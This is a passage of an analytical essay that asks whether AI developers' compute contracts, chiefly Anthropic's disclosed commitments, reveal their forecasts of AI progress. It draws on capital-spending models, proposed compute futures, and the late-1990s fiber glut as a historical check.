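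The $200 billion figure leaves out some compute that Anthropic expects to buy under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. These could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion as suppliers deliver the capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). This estimate probably includes the later Google TPU capacity, and the filing keeps it separate from the total, so an analyst can add the two without double counting. If the spending were spread evenly over 2028 to 2031, about three-quarters of it would fall before 2031.

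The schedule also includes $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable payments, which may never be made. Nearly all of this falls after September 2027. If it follows the same timing as the rest of the later payments, about $96 billion of it falls before 2031.

| Payments counted | Per year, October 2027 to 2030 | Revenue needed at 58% | Multiple of third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule without conditional or terminable deals | $88bn | $151bn | 2.2 |
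| Schedule as filed | $117bn | $202bn | 3.0 |
| Schedule plus deals without fixed amounts | $152bn to $158bn | $262bn to $272bn | About 4 |

The first row shows the revenue Anthropic needs to cover only its firmest commitments. The last row is better evidence of what Anthropic hopes to sell, because it includes capacity the company wants even where it isn't bound to a fixed amount. All three rows allow for training as well as serving customers, since the 58% covers both. None includes the SpaceXAI fees that Anthropic could cancel, so keeping that capacity would raise the figure in every row.

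### The revenue that would keep Anthropic solvent

Breaking even is a stricter test than surviving, because Anthropic can spend its savings. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale raised another $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. The total is about $213 billion before fees.

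On the slowdown path, Anthropic would have $81.7 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027. Other costs would take a third of it, leaving about $54 billion for a $70.7 billion compute bill, so the company would draw about $16 billion from its savings. The remaining $197 billion of savings could cover about $61 billion a year of the compute bills from October 2027 through 2030. Revenue would have to cover the other $57 billion or so a year, which would require about $85 billion of annual revenue if other costs still took a third.

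On the slowdown path, revenue levels off at about $84 billion, so Anthropic's savings would run out around the end of 2030. Trouble would start sooner, because lenders and suppliers would see the savings shrinking with another $449 billion of obligations due from 2031 onward. But dropping the conditional deals would cut the yearly bill by about $30 billion and give Anthropic far more time.

Without the share sale, Anthropic would have had only its September savings and would have needed about $122 billion of revenue a year instead of $85 billion, under the same forecast and contracts. Commitments that grow after a company raises money may therefore show only that it can now survive a larger mistake.

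The $85 billion figure also gives a rough lower bound on Anthropic's median forecast, if Amodei's description of the policy is accurate. A company that insists on surviving its 10th-percentile outcome must believe that this outcome is at least $85 billion a year. The lower bound on its median is then $142 billion with a spread of 0.4, $237 billion with 0.8, and almost $400 billion with 1.2. The $237 billion figure is close to the break-even estimate, but the spread, which no filing discloses, affects the answer more than any of the contract terms.

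## Moving from expected demand to expected AI progress

A developer can expect more demand without expecting much better models, so an analyst has to split the revenue growth that a commitment requires:

revenue growth = growth from wider use × growth from better models

Anthropic's payments through 2030 require average revenue of about three times its rate in the third quarter of 2026. If wider use of today's models could double revenue, better models would have to raise it by only another 50%. If wider use could triple revenue, Anthropic would not need better models to make the payments.

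No filing gives the split, but Amodei gave Patel a reason to expect much wider use. Startups adopt Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, many months before large companies do, because a large company has to clear legal and security checks and then roll the tool out to thousands of developers. Revenue therefore lags behind the models, and some future growth will come from existing models.

Better models still matter, because a developer that stopped improving would lose customers to its rivals. But a developer can avoid this by keeping up with its rivals, whether the whole field moves quickly or slowly. A large commitment is better evidence that a developer expects to stay competitive than of how fast it expects AI to improve.

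### Inferring productivity from capital spending

The strongest case for inferring expected AI progress from spending uses the companies that build most of the data centers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
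|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $155bn | $150bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |

They assume that these companies invest to maximize their value, so that the last dollar they spend at least breaks even. Spending on this scale would then make sense only if the companies believed that their capital had become much more productive. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Find the capital stock before the boom. The model treats 2022 spending as replacement of worn-out equipment, and AI equipment as losing a quarter of its value each year. The stock was therefore $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion.
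2. Link capital to productivity. In the model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so a company whose productivity doubles wants twice as much equipment.
3. Add up spending from 2024 to 2027, which comes to $2,452 billion. It has to replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand that stock to m times its size and replace three years' wear on the larger stock.
4. Solve for m:

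2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m]

With m = 2.7, the spending makes sense if AI-sector productivity rose about 2.7-fold. "Productivity" here covers anything that makes the equipment earn more, including better models and customers becoming more willing to pay for existing ones. The figure describes what managers believe, and they may be wrong.

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. The table repeats the calculation with one change at a time.

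| Change | Implied productivity multiple |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Leave out the 2027 estimate | 2.0 |
| Equipment lasts six years instead of four | 2.3 |
| Investors' required return falls from 15% to 10% | 2.2 |
| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and stayed constant | 4.4 |

The required return drops out of the original calculation because the model holds it constant. If it fell, more equipment would be worth buying even with no gain in productivity. Backstops and supplier investments may have lowered it for some projects, although Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen.

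The multiple also varies between companies investing in the same technology: it is 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022, so almost any large data-center program would produce a high multiple, and the difference probably doesn't mean that Oracle is three times as optimistic about AI as Amazon.

The 2027 estimate has a different problem because it depends partly on compute contracts. None of the five companies had given formal guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter built the figure from other disclosures. Amazon's $285 billion is based partly on OpenAI's commitment to use 2 GW of its Trainium chips and Anthropic's commitment to use 5 GW. Alphabet's $255 billion is based on agreements to supply its TPU chips. These two figures make up half of the 2027 total. A forecaster who treats Anthropic's contracts and Amazon's spending as separate evidence of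 AI progress is partly counting Anthropic's forecast twice.

### From 5 to 58 points of growth

Wachter and Wachter then ask what the productivity jump would do to the US economy by 2030. They allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Added GDP growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5 points |
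| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20 points |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58 points |

In the model, the AI sector makes up about 3.1% of output before the boom, and the growth figures follow almost entirely from that share. If the sector grows 2.7-fold, it adds about 5% to the economy. Three such jumps multiply the sector by almost 20 and add nearly 60%.

Only the 5-point figure comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of each later jump because even odds represent the greatest uncertainty. The probability-weighted average of the three scenarios is about 26 points, more than half of it from the singularity scenario. With a 10% chance of each jump, the average would be about 8.5 points. The 58-point figure is therefore the effect if two more jumps happen, and it is no evidence that companies expect them.

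Even the 5 points depend on the companies spending sensibly. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that a bubble or rivalry between the companies could inflate spending. Cautious managers, or companies with enough market power to hold back supply, could invest too little. The figure is most useful as an estimate of how much more productive AI would have to become for the spending to pay off.

### Whether only AGI could justify the plans

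In 2025, companies were discussing 100 GW or even 250 GW of new AI data centers. The venture investor David Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people, would justify them. He also thought the spending implied a rising chance of AGI, even though progress had slowed and leading researchers were pushing back their estimates of when it would arrive.

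AI progress sped up. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. Revenue grew even faster. Cahn put Anthropic's at a little over $5 billion a year, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annual rate was $68 billion, about 13 times as much. After that growth, the further threefold rise needed to cover Anthropic's signed contracts no longer seems to require AGI.

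Cahn was writing about plans for the whole decade, though, and those are much larger. Amodei puts the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. If compute takes 58% of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter, the revenue required is:

| Data centers | Compute cost per year | Revenue needed per year | Share of the world's $50tn wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | $1.0tn to $1.5tn | $1.7tn to $2.6tn | 3% to 5% |
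| 250 GW | $2.5tn to $3.8tn | $4.3tn to $6.5tn | 9% to 13% |

The wage figure is Patel's rough estimate. Customers will not pay as much as they gain from AI, so suppose they keep half of the gain. AI would then have to be worth 7% to 10% of the wage bill to support 100 GW, and tools well short of AGI might be worth that much. To support 250 GW, it would have to be worth 17% to 26%, which would probably require AI to do a large share of people's work outright. Cahn's argument is therefore much stronger for the top of the range than for the bottom.

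Wachter and Wachter's model implies that Cahn's 100 GW needs another jump nearly as large as the first, if building a gigawatt costs $40 billion, the high end of an estimate they cite. Their moderate scenario supports $1.76 trillion of AI capital, which is 44 GW at that price. One further jump supports 119 GW and two support 319 GW. They instead convert the $1.76 trillion to 141 GW, which would exceed Cahn's figure without another jump. But they use $12.5 billion per gigawatt, which comes from Amodei's range for the cost of a year's use, and converting a capital stock requires the cost of building.

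The revenue record also does not show how much growth came from AI progress, because Anthropic's models improved while its revenue grew. Some of the 13-fold rise came from better models and some from wider use of existing ones. The record does show that revenue can grow very quickly before AGI. In February, when Anthropic's revenue was more than double the figure Cahn had used, Amodei said AGI had not arrived.

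### Why a developer expecting genius-level AI might buy less

Patel pressed Amodei on why Anthropic was buying so little compute. The company had predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields, a level Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center." Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. He argued that if existing companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI. If he is right, Anthropic's restraint suggests that it expects less progress than it predicted.

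Amodei replied that capability and revenue arrive at different times. He put the chance of reaching that level within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three. He was much less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. It could take a year or two, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and a cure discovered by AI would still need testing, approval and manufacture. Anthropic would owe its compute payments throughout the delay, and misjudging the timing by a year could bankrupt it.

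To see how much the delay matters, suppose a developer sees a 50% chance that genius-level AI arrives in 2027, 30% in 2028 and 20% in 2029. Large revenue has a 40% chance of following one year later, 40% two years later and 20% three years later.

| By the end of | Chance that the capability exists | Chance that large revenue has followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 0% |
| 2028 | 80% | 20% |
| 2029 | 100% | 52% |
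| 2030 | 100% | 82% |

This developer is 80% sure of genius-level AI by the end of 2028, but ordering trillions of dollars of compute for that year would be reckless. A second developer might expect genius-level AI to arrive on the slower schedule in the last column, with revenue following immediately. Both would order about the same amount of compute, although their forecasts of AI progress differ by more than a year.

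Patel's best response was that geniuses need not wait for customers if they can improve AI directly. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns. Raising the share of compute spent on training from 50% to 70% gives a model only 1.4 times as much compute, and he thought the money would often do more good elsewhere. Patel doubted that returns would fall so fast for a genius. Even if Patel is right, research brings in no revenue until someone buys the resulting models, so a company that could go bankrupt still has to be careful.

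The companies best able to act on Patel's argument are those that could survive the delay, such as Amazon and Alphabet, but their spending falls well short of what it would justify. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's country of geniuses as 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times the output their model gives the AI sector in 2027, and reaching it would take about three more 2.7-fold jumps. Current spending requires only the first jump. The richest companies may doubt that genius-level AI is coming, expect it after today's chips have worn out, or share Amodei's worry about the delay. Their spending is consistent with any of these explanations.

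Amodei also argued that the whole industry was already on Patel's path. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 GW in 2026 and that construction was tripling each year, which would reach about 300 GW in 2029 and cost trillions of dollars a year. This is an extrapolation, and few contracts cover that much capacity that far ahead.

Anthropic's own contracts are more modest. Patel guessed that its compute bill would reach about $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028, and Amodei said Patel's numbers were too small. Anthropic has since disclosed obligations of $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030.

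In Amodei's slowest plausible case, industry revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 and trillions by 2030. The $200 billion a year that Anthropic needs on average would fit that case, but it would also fit one in which industry revenue never reached the trillions.

### How much spending a belief in automation would justify

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, applies Patel's question to the whole economy. It links spending on compute to the share of human tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic growth. It then calculates the investment path that would leave people best off. Under its default assumptions, that path requires trillions of dollars a year, many times what the industry was spending.

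The gap is weak evidence that companies doubt rapid automation. GATE includes the benefits to everyone, while a developer collects only part of them and may go bankrupt before the returns arrive. An economy as a whole doesn't face the same bankruptcy risk, so it can sensibly invest far more on the same forecast.

A much simpler calculation shows how many beliefs can lie behind one level of spending:

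justified compute spending = chance of automation × wage bill × share of work automated × share of the value developers keep × share of revenue spent on compute

Take Patel's $50 trillion wage bill, and suppose that developers keep 20% of the value and spend half of their revenue on compute. All of these beliefs then justify about $830 billion a year:

- certainty that AI will do a sixth of all work,
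- a 50% chance that it will do a third, and
- a 25% chance that it will do two-thirds.

That sum is close to the $755 billion the five companies forecast for 2026. The same spending could follow from the first belief, that AI will be a very useful tool, or from the last, a gamble on something near AGI. If developers kept 10% of the value instead of 20%, the automation required would double in every case.

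### What compute futures would add

A futures price might give a cleaner forecast than a private contract, since many traders would set it. On August 11, 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs several large US futures exchanges, announced two compute futures contracts that would start trading on October 5 and promised "a window into future AI spending."

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes monthly contracts for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200, reaching 36 months ahead. Each contract covers 730 hours of one chip, about a month of continuous use, and settles in cash against an index of hourly rents from the data company Silicon Data. A buyer who locked in $3 an hour would receive $730 if the contract settled at $4.

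A review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator, then delayed the launch. The CFTC asked for public comment on August 19, according to Reuters' *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows* (2026). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*. CME would not have approval by early October, according to Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*.

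The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Rival exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval in mid-November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

CME's contracts therefore appear to have produced no trading volume and no forward curve (the series of prices for successive future months). Silicon Data publishes a curve that also reaches 36 months, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*). That curve comes from a data company and lacks the discipline of an exchange, where people lose money on bad forecasts.

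If trading begins, prices should depend heavily on expectations. A trader can buy oil today, store it and deliver it next year, which ties next year's price to today's. Nobody can store an hour of chip time, as the same article notes, so the futures price will reflect the rents traders expect, plus some payment for taking risk.

Expected rent is still a poor measure of expected AI progress, because it mixes demand with the supply of chips and the aging of the particular chip. In a simple model:

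future rent = today's rent × (growth in spending ÷ growth in computing supply) × the chip's remaining usefulness

Suppose an H100 rents for $2.00 an hour today and its two-year future trades at $1.00.

| Possible future | Spending on compute | Supply of compute | H100's remaining usefulness | Rent in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom with many new chips | 9 times | 12 times | Two-thirds | $1.00 |
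| Moderate growth | 2 times | 3 times | Three-quarters | $1.00 |
| Slow growth with little aging | 1.5 times | 3 times | Unchanged | $1.00 |

The same price is consistent with spending growing ninefold or by half. A falling forward curve could therefore accompany very fast AI progress, especially if progress made older chips obsolete.

Comparing H100 and B200 contracts would help a little. A general surge in demand should raise both rents together, so the ratio between them would mostly reflect how quickly the older chip is aging. If H100 rents fell much faster than B200 rents, traders would probably be expecting new models that run poorly on old chips. The ratio would be closer to a forecast of technical change than either price alone, though the B200 would be aging too.

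The index may also not reflect the computing that developers buy. It tracks on-demand rental prices, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, while Anthropic's large contracts run for years and much of its capacity uses Google and Amazon chips. Identical chips can also deliver different amounts of work. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to slow connections between chips, overheating and hardware faults. Their company sells a competing way of measuring compute, but the causes they list are familiar.

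The market would also start very small compared with the private contracts. At $3.33 an hour, a rent that Wachter and Wachter take from SpaceX's share filing, one contract would be worth about $2,400. It would take about 48 million contracts to cover one year of Anthropic's average payments after September 2027.

A successful futures market could make private contracts harder to interpret. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) reports that Don Wilson, whose trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, expects such tools to reduce the industry's capital costs. A supplier that had protected itself against falling rents with futures would need a smaller take-or-pay minimum from its customers. Firm commitments could then shrink even if developers expected as much progress as before.

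### What contracts add to public capability trends

Forecasters already have benchmark scores and other public measures of AI capabilities, which cover models that companies have tested or released. Forward contracts add information about future computing power, even if a developer signed them for reasons unrelated to its beliefs about AI.

Amodei told Patel that results on many training tasks rise log-linearly, so each doubling of training adds roughly the same gain. Anthropic's disclosed payments grow by about 26% a year from late 2026 through 2030. Growth at that rate would give about a fifth of the yearly gain from tripling, if chip prices stayed the same and training kept a constant share of compute. This does not show that progress will slow that much, because newer chips do more work per dollar and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts for the later years. The payment schedule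 is better used as a lower limit on compute.

Contracts might also reflect private evidence. In the same interview, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers became about 20% less productive with AI tools. An outsider relying on that study would have expected slower progress than someone with Anthropic's internal experience, which informed the contracts Anthropic was signing.

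Inside knowledge did not make Anthropic's revenue forecasts accurate, however. The range Amodei gave in December 2025 proved too low, and in February he guessed that the tenfold yearly growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Extending the tenfold trend from $10 billion in January would have given about $42 billion a year by mid-August, which was closer than his guess but still well below the actual third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. One unusual year can't show whether Anthropic also misjudged its models, but it gives a forecaster little reason to prefer the company's private forecast to the public trend.

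### Testing whether commitments come before progress

The disclosure claim makes a prediction that forecasters can check. If contracts reveal private forecasts, then an unexpectedly large increase in firm commitments should come before an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The test would take five steps:

1. Record each developer's firm commitments every quarter, dated by when it signed them and sorted as in the Anthropic ledger.
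2. Predict each quarter's figure from public information, including revenue growth, cash raised, chip rents and the recent capability trend. The difference between the actual and predicted figures is the surprise.
3. Choose a capability measure before looking at the results. One candidate is the length of software task that a developer's best model can complete half the time, which the evaluator METR estimates.
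4. Measure how far that developer's later models land above or below the earlier trend.
5. Compare the commitment surprises with the capability surprises, and check the timing.

Timing matters because a contract can be followed by progress for several reasons.

| When capability beats its trend | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Before the developer signs | The developer was reacting to progress |
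| After signing but before the chips arrive | The developer had private evidence of progress |
| After the chips arrive | The extra computing may have caused the gain |

The middle period is the useful one because chips that have not arrived cannot have trained anything. It usually lasts a year or more. A developer might have rented short-term capacity in the meantime, so the analyst would also need to check for that.

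The main obstacle is the small amount of data. Anthropic's exit terms became public only in October 2026, and OpenAI's are still unknown. Two companies reporting every quarter would produce 12 surprises in a year and a half. If commitments were useless as a signal, capability would move in the same direction as the surprise about half the time. Nine or more matches out of 12 would happen by luck about 7% of the time, and ten or more about 2% of the time, so fewer than ten would be unconvincing. The threshold is actually higher, because a chip shortage or a funding boom affects both companies at once, so their surprises are not independent.

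## Checking the method against fiber networks and gas terminals

Compute contracts are too new to show whether the forecasts behind them were right. US telecom companies laid long-distance fiber networks in the late 1990s, and energy companies paid for gas import terminals in the following decade. Both building booms are over and both went wrong, so they show which mistakes a careful reading of their contracts would have caught and which it would have missed.

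### How much fiber the builders laid

A fiber-optic cable holds many strands. Route miles measure the length of the cable's path, while fiber miles add up the lengths of all its strands. US long-distance carriers had about 108,000 route miles and 2.8 million fiber miles at the end of 1995, according to government figures quoted in *BOOM! there goes WorldCom* (1997), a post on a network engineers' mailing list. That is an average of about 26 strands per route.

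Fiber construction took off in 1997. Congress had opened telephone markets to more competition the year before, and equipment makers were finding ways to send far more data through each strand of fiber. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue that the episode can be understood only in light of these two changes, which made forecasts of the industry's future highly uncertain.

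*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) counts the route miles of carriers that had a national network or had announced plans for one. Each carrier's total includes routes where it held only a long-term right to use another company's fiber or conduit.

| Year | Total route miles | Route miles the carriers owned | Telecom revenue per total route mile (1990 = 1) |
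|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 104,000 | 101,000 | 1.05 |
| 1997 | 135,000 | 115,000 | 0.87 |
| 1998 | 190,000 | 140,000 | 0.64 |
| 1999 | 281,000 | 175,000 | 0.47 |
| 2000 | 355,000 | 200,000 | 0.39 |
| 2001 | 396,000 | 211,000 | 0.35 |

In five years the total nearly quadrupled and the number of national networks rose from seven to 19. Revenue across the telecom industry grew only 27% after inflation. Builders laid about $90 billion of fiber in four years, according to Internet News' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* (2001), and the industry's debt reached $650 billion.

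The bust began in 2000. The annual price of a link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million that year to $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to Charles Gerena at the Richmond Fed. By September 2002, most long-haul data carriers had filed for bankruptcy, Dreazen reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. Global Crossing, whose network linked more than 200 cities, failed with $12.5 billion in debt, and two Asian companies offered $750 million for control of it, according to Knowledge at Wharton. There were more than 60 telecom bankruptcies, according to Communications of the ACM.

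The research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7% of the new fiber was in use in 2002, while Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* gives 5%. These averages describe individual carriers poorly, as Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* notes, and established carriers generally used more of their capacity than newcomers did.

The low share of fiber in use also makes the waste look larger than it was. Lighting a fiber means attaching the lasers and switches that send data through it. Qwest, one of the new builders, said this cost one to two times as much as laying the fiber (Shread 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). An unlit strand had therefore cost only a third to a half as much as a lit one.

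Adding spare strands while a trench is open also costs far less than digging it up again. Under the newsvendor rule, if a strand costs a tenth of what it would earn in use and is worth nothing idle, a builder should lay enough to meet the 90th percentile of its demand forecast. With a spread of 1.2, that is about 4.6 times the median, so nearly 80% of the strands would be dark at median demand. It would be hard to justify 97% this way.

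### A growth rate that was out of date

Builders and their backers justified the spending with the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The figure came from UUNET, the internet subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. Dreazen found that a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi attributed the estimate to Michael O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist.

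The following spring, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated the figure as fact in its introduction and credited it to UUNET only six pages later. WorldCom was the only source for the figure in the government reports that repeated it. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that in late 2000 the head of Level 3, another new builder, was still citing a doubling every three or four months as proof that fiber supply could not meet demand.

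The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the public online. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), by two researchers at AT&T, estimated the traffic on US internet backbones, the main long-distance links. The last column below shows what traffic would have been if it had kept doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996.

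| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

Internet traffic was about doubling each year, which is very fast but far short of the claimed doubling every three months. Most internet providers did not publish their traffic, so the estimates have wide ranges. Even so, simple arithmetic ruled the claim out. If traffic had grown that fast from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, every US internet user would have needed about 5 megabits per second around the clock. Most people then had modems that ran at no more than 28 kilobits per second, and they usually used them for less than an hour a day.

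UUNET seems to have been describing its network's capacity. O'Dell's slides from May 2000 show it growing about sevenfold a year. By the end of that year, O'Dell was writing that traffic doubled annually while capacity grew eightfold, according to an email from Odlyzko that Mauch (2010) quotes. Capacity growth shows what a company is building, so treating it as evidence of demand makes every expansion appear to justify the next one.

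The distinction would not have mattered if users filled whatever capacity they got. The Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman wrote in 1998 that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used." Coffman and Odlyzko checked this against JANET, the British academic network, which doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998. JANET described brisk use of the new link in a press release, but traffic rose by less than a third. Traffic on the Swiss academic network's link to the US grew at a steady 88% a year for almost five years, even when the network tripled the link's capacity.

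### Five times the fiber and 500 times the capacity

Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002), compared the supply of fiber capacity in the US with demand for it from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. Fiber miles grew fivefold. New equipment sent many colors of light through each strand at once, so a strand could carry about 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

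The fourfold figure is based on the traffic the networks carried in 1997. Odlyzko estimated how much of the bandwidth each kind of traffic used and how fast it was growing. The last column compounds those growth rates over four years.

| Traffic | Share of bandwidth, 1997 | Growth per year | Size in 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
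| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Builders used the wrong growth rate for internet traffic and applied it to the whole network, even though nine-tenths of the bandwidth carried slower-growing traffic. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, the total in the table would have grown about 2,500-fold, and a 500-fold expansion would have looked cautious.

Without the new equipment, fiber miles would roughly have matched demand. Most of the glut came from a gain in efficiency, so someone who correctly forecast both traffic and the miles under construction would still have missed the glut. If AI models made an equally large efficiency gain and needed less computing per task, a developer could be left with contracts for far more chips than its customers use. The effect would probably be milder than in fiber, because developers can use spare chips for research.

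Many engineers knew that the traffic claim was false. Odlyzko's 2010 *summary on Internet traffic growth myths* collected their recollections. By the late 1990s, veterans at large networks could tell from the traffic they exchanged with UUNET that UUNET's traffic was growing far more slowly than claimed. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to a colleague. Genuity, a smaller carrier, decided that contradicting the claim would make people suspect it of losing market share.

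AT&T managers were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, although the company's own researchers had measured a doubling. Odlyzko corrected them at the end of 2000 and was surprised that many were disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the company was gaining share, but the belief that it was losing share had helped the managers' unit get money from head office.

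This is a problem for the disclosure claim, which assumes that a company's commitments reflect its best private evidence. Engineers whom nobody asks may have that evidence, or managers who benefit from a bigger budget. The newest fiber builders had even less evidence. Level 3 and Williams, which built more than 33,000 route miles after 1996, started from nothing and so had no long-distance traffic of their own to measure. An AI developer with paying customers knows much more about its market than they did.

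### When carriers bought from one another

Much of the apparent expansion consisted of carriers sharing routes. A carrier could sell an indefeasible right of use, which lets the buyer use conduit space or unlit fiber strands, typically for 20 years. Carriers often swapped these rights on different routes and promoted the swaps as a cheap way to build a network quickly. Some swapped rights they had obtained in earlier swaps.

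Hogendorn traced each route through company filings and press releases. Carriers added roughly 292,000 route miles between 1996 and 2001 but owned only about 110,000 of them. Metromedia advertised an 18,000-mile network and owned 255 miles of it. Global Crossing had 20,000 route miles in the US and owned none of them.

Such deals can look like demand. Suppose two carriers each sell the other a 20-year right to use network capacity for $100 million. Neither ends up with more cash, and no customer has sent more data, but their signed contracts would add up to $200 million of sales. If each carrier counted its sale as revenue at once and spread the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each would also report $95 million of extra profit that year.

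The rights were also less binding than their name suggests. The parties could dissolve them by agreement, and bankruptcy courts often set them aside. The Florida carrier EPIK's network shrank from 11,500 route miles in 2000 to 1,244 a year later, because other companies owned almost all the rest.

Hogendorn concludes that the damage came from carriers' willingness to share routes, which let 19 networks compete on price, and that carriers did not build too many routes. This is convincing for routes, but carriers could have chosen a reasonable number of them and still buried far too many strands of fiber along each one. Odlyzko's comparison shows a huge excess of potential capacity.

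Separating binding payments from announced totals, the first step in reading a compute contract, would have cut the apparent fiber expansion by more than half. Removing double-counted sites similarly corrects the apparent expansion of compute. Contracts can also make demand look stronger than it is when suppliers invest in the AI developers that buy from them, although those developers are using real capacity in a sold-out market. The best check is to trace the money to a customer outside the industry.

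### Real demand, late revenue and lost investments

People who compare AI with the fiber boom often merge three questions: whether demand was growing, whether it grew in time to pay for the networks, and who ended up better off. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) makes a similar distinction by describing AI as a real technological revolution in which some assets may still be overpriced.

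Demand for fiber was growing quickly, so it would have been a mistake to read the bankruptcies as proof that the internet was a fad. By December 2002, US backbones carried between 80,000 and 140,000 terabytes a month, at least 50 times as much as six years earlier.

The problem was how long demand would take to catch up with capacity. If potential capacity grew 500-fold while demand grew fourfold, demand had to grow another 125-fold to close the gap. That would take seven years if demand doubled annually and about 14 years at 40% a year, the growth in internet traffic that a WorldCom executive expected for 2003. Careful analysts expected a much quicker recovery. In July 2001, Coffman and Odlyzko thought supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years, and in December, Henderson (2001) reported a forecast that dark fiber could run out by 2004.

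The fiber market began to recover around 2006. *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006) reports that buyers saw prices rising again, Google was interested in dark fiber, and transatlantic traffic had grown about 40% in a year. Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* reports that households signing up for broadband were leading the recovery. During the bust, there had been plenty of long-distance capacity but too few fast connections to homes and offices. Much of the fiber from the 1990s was still dark a decade later, but companies were laying new cable anyway.

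The original investors had mostly lost their money by then. To an investor who needs a 15% yearly return, revenue that arrives seven years late is worth only 38 cents on the dollar, even if every later forecast comes true, and few could afford to wait. According to OECD figures reported by Caslon, US companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for about $4 billion from 2000 to 2004. The buyers paid roughly 13 cents on the dollar for working networks, and internet users got cheap capacity.

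### Gas terminals at Sabine Pass

The fiber contracts were often weak, so their poor record as forecasts is not very surprising. The contracts for Cheniere's gas terminal at Sabine Pass, Louisiana, were about as strong as contracts get. In the early 2000s, energy companies expected the US to run short of gas and planned to import it by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled until it becomes liquid. Cheniere built the terminal to turn imported LNG back into gas.

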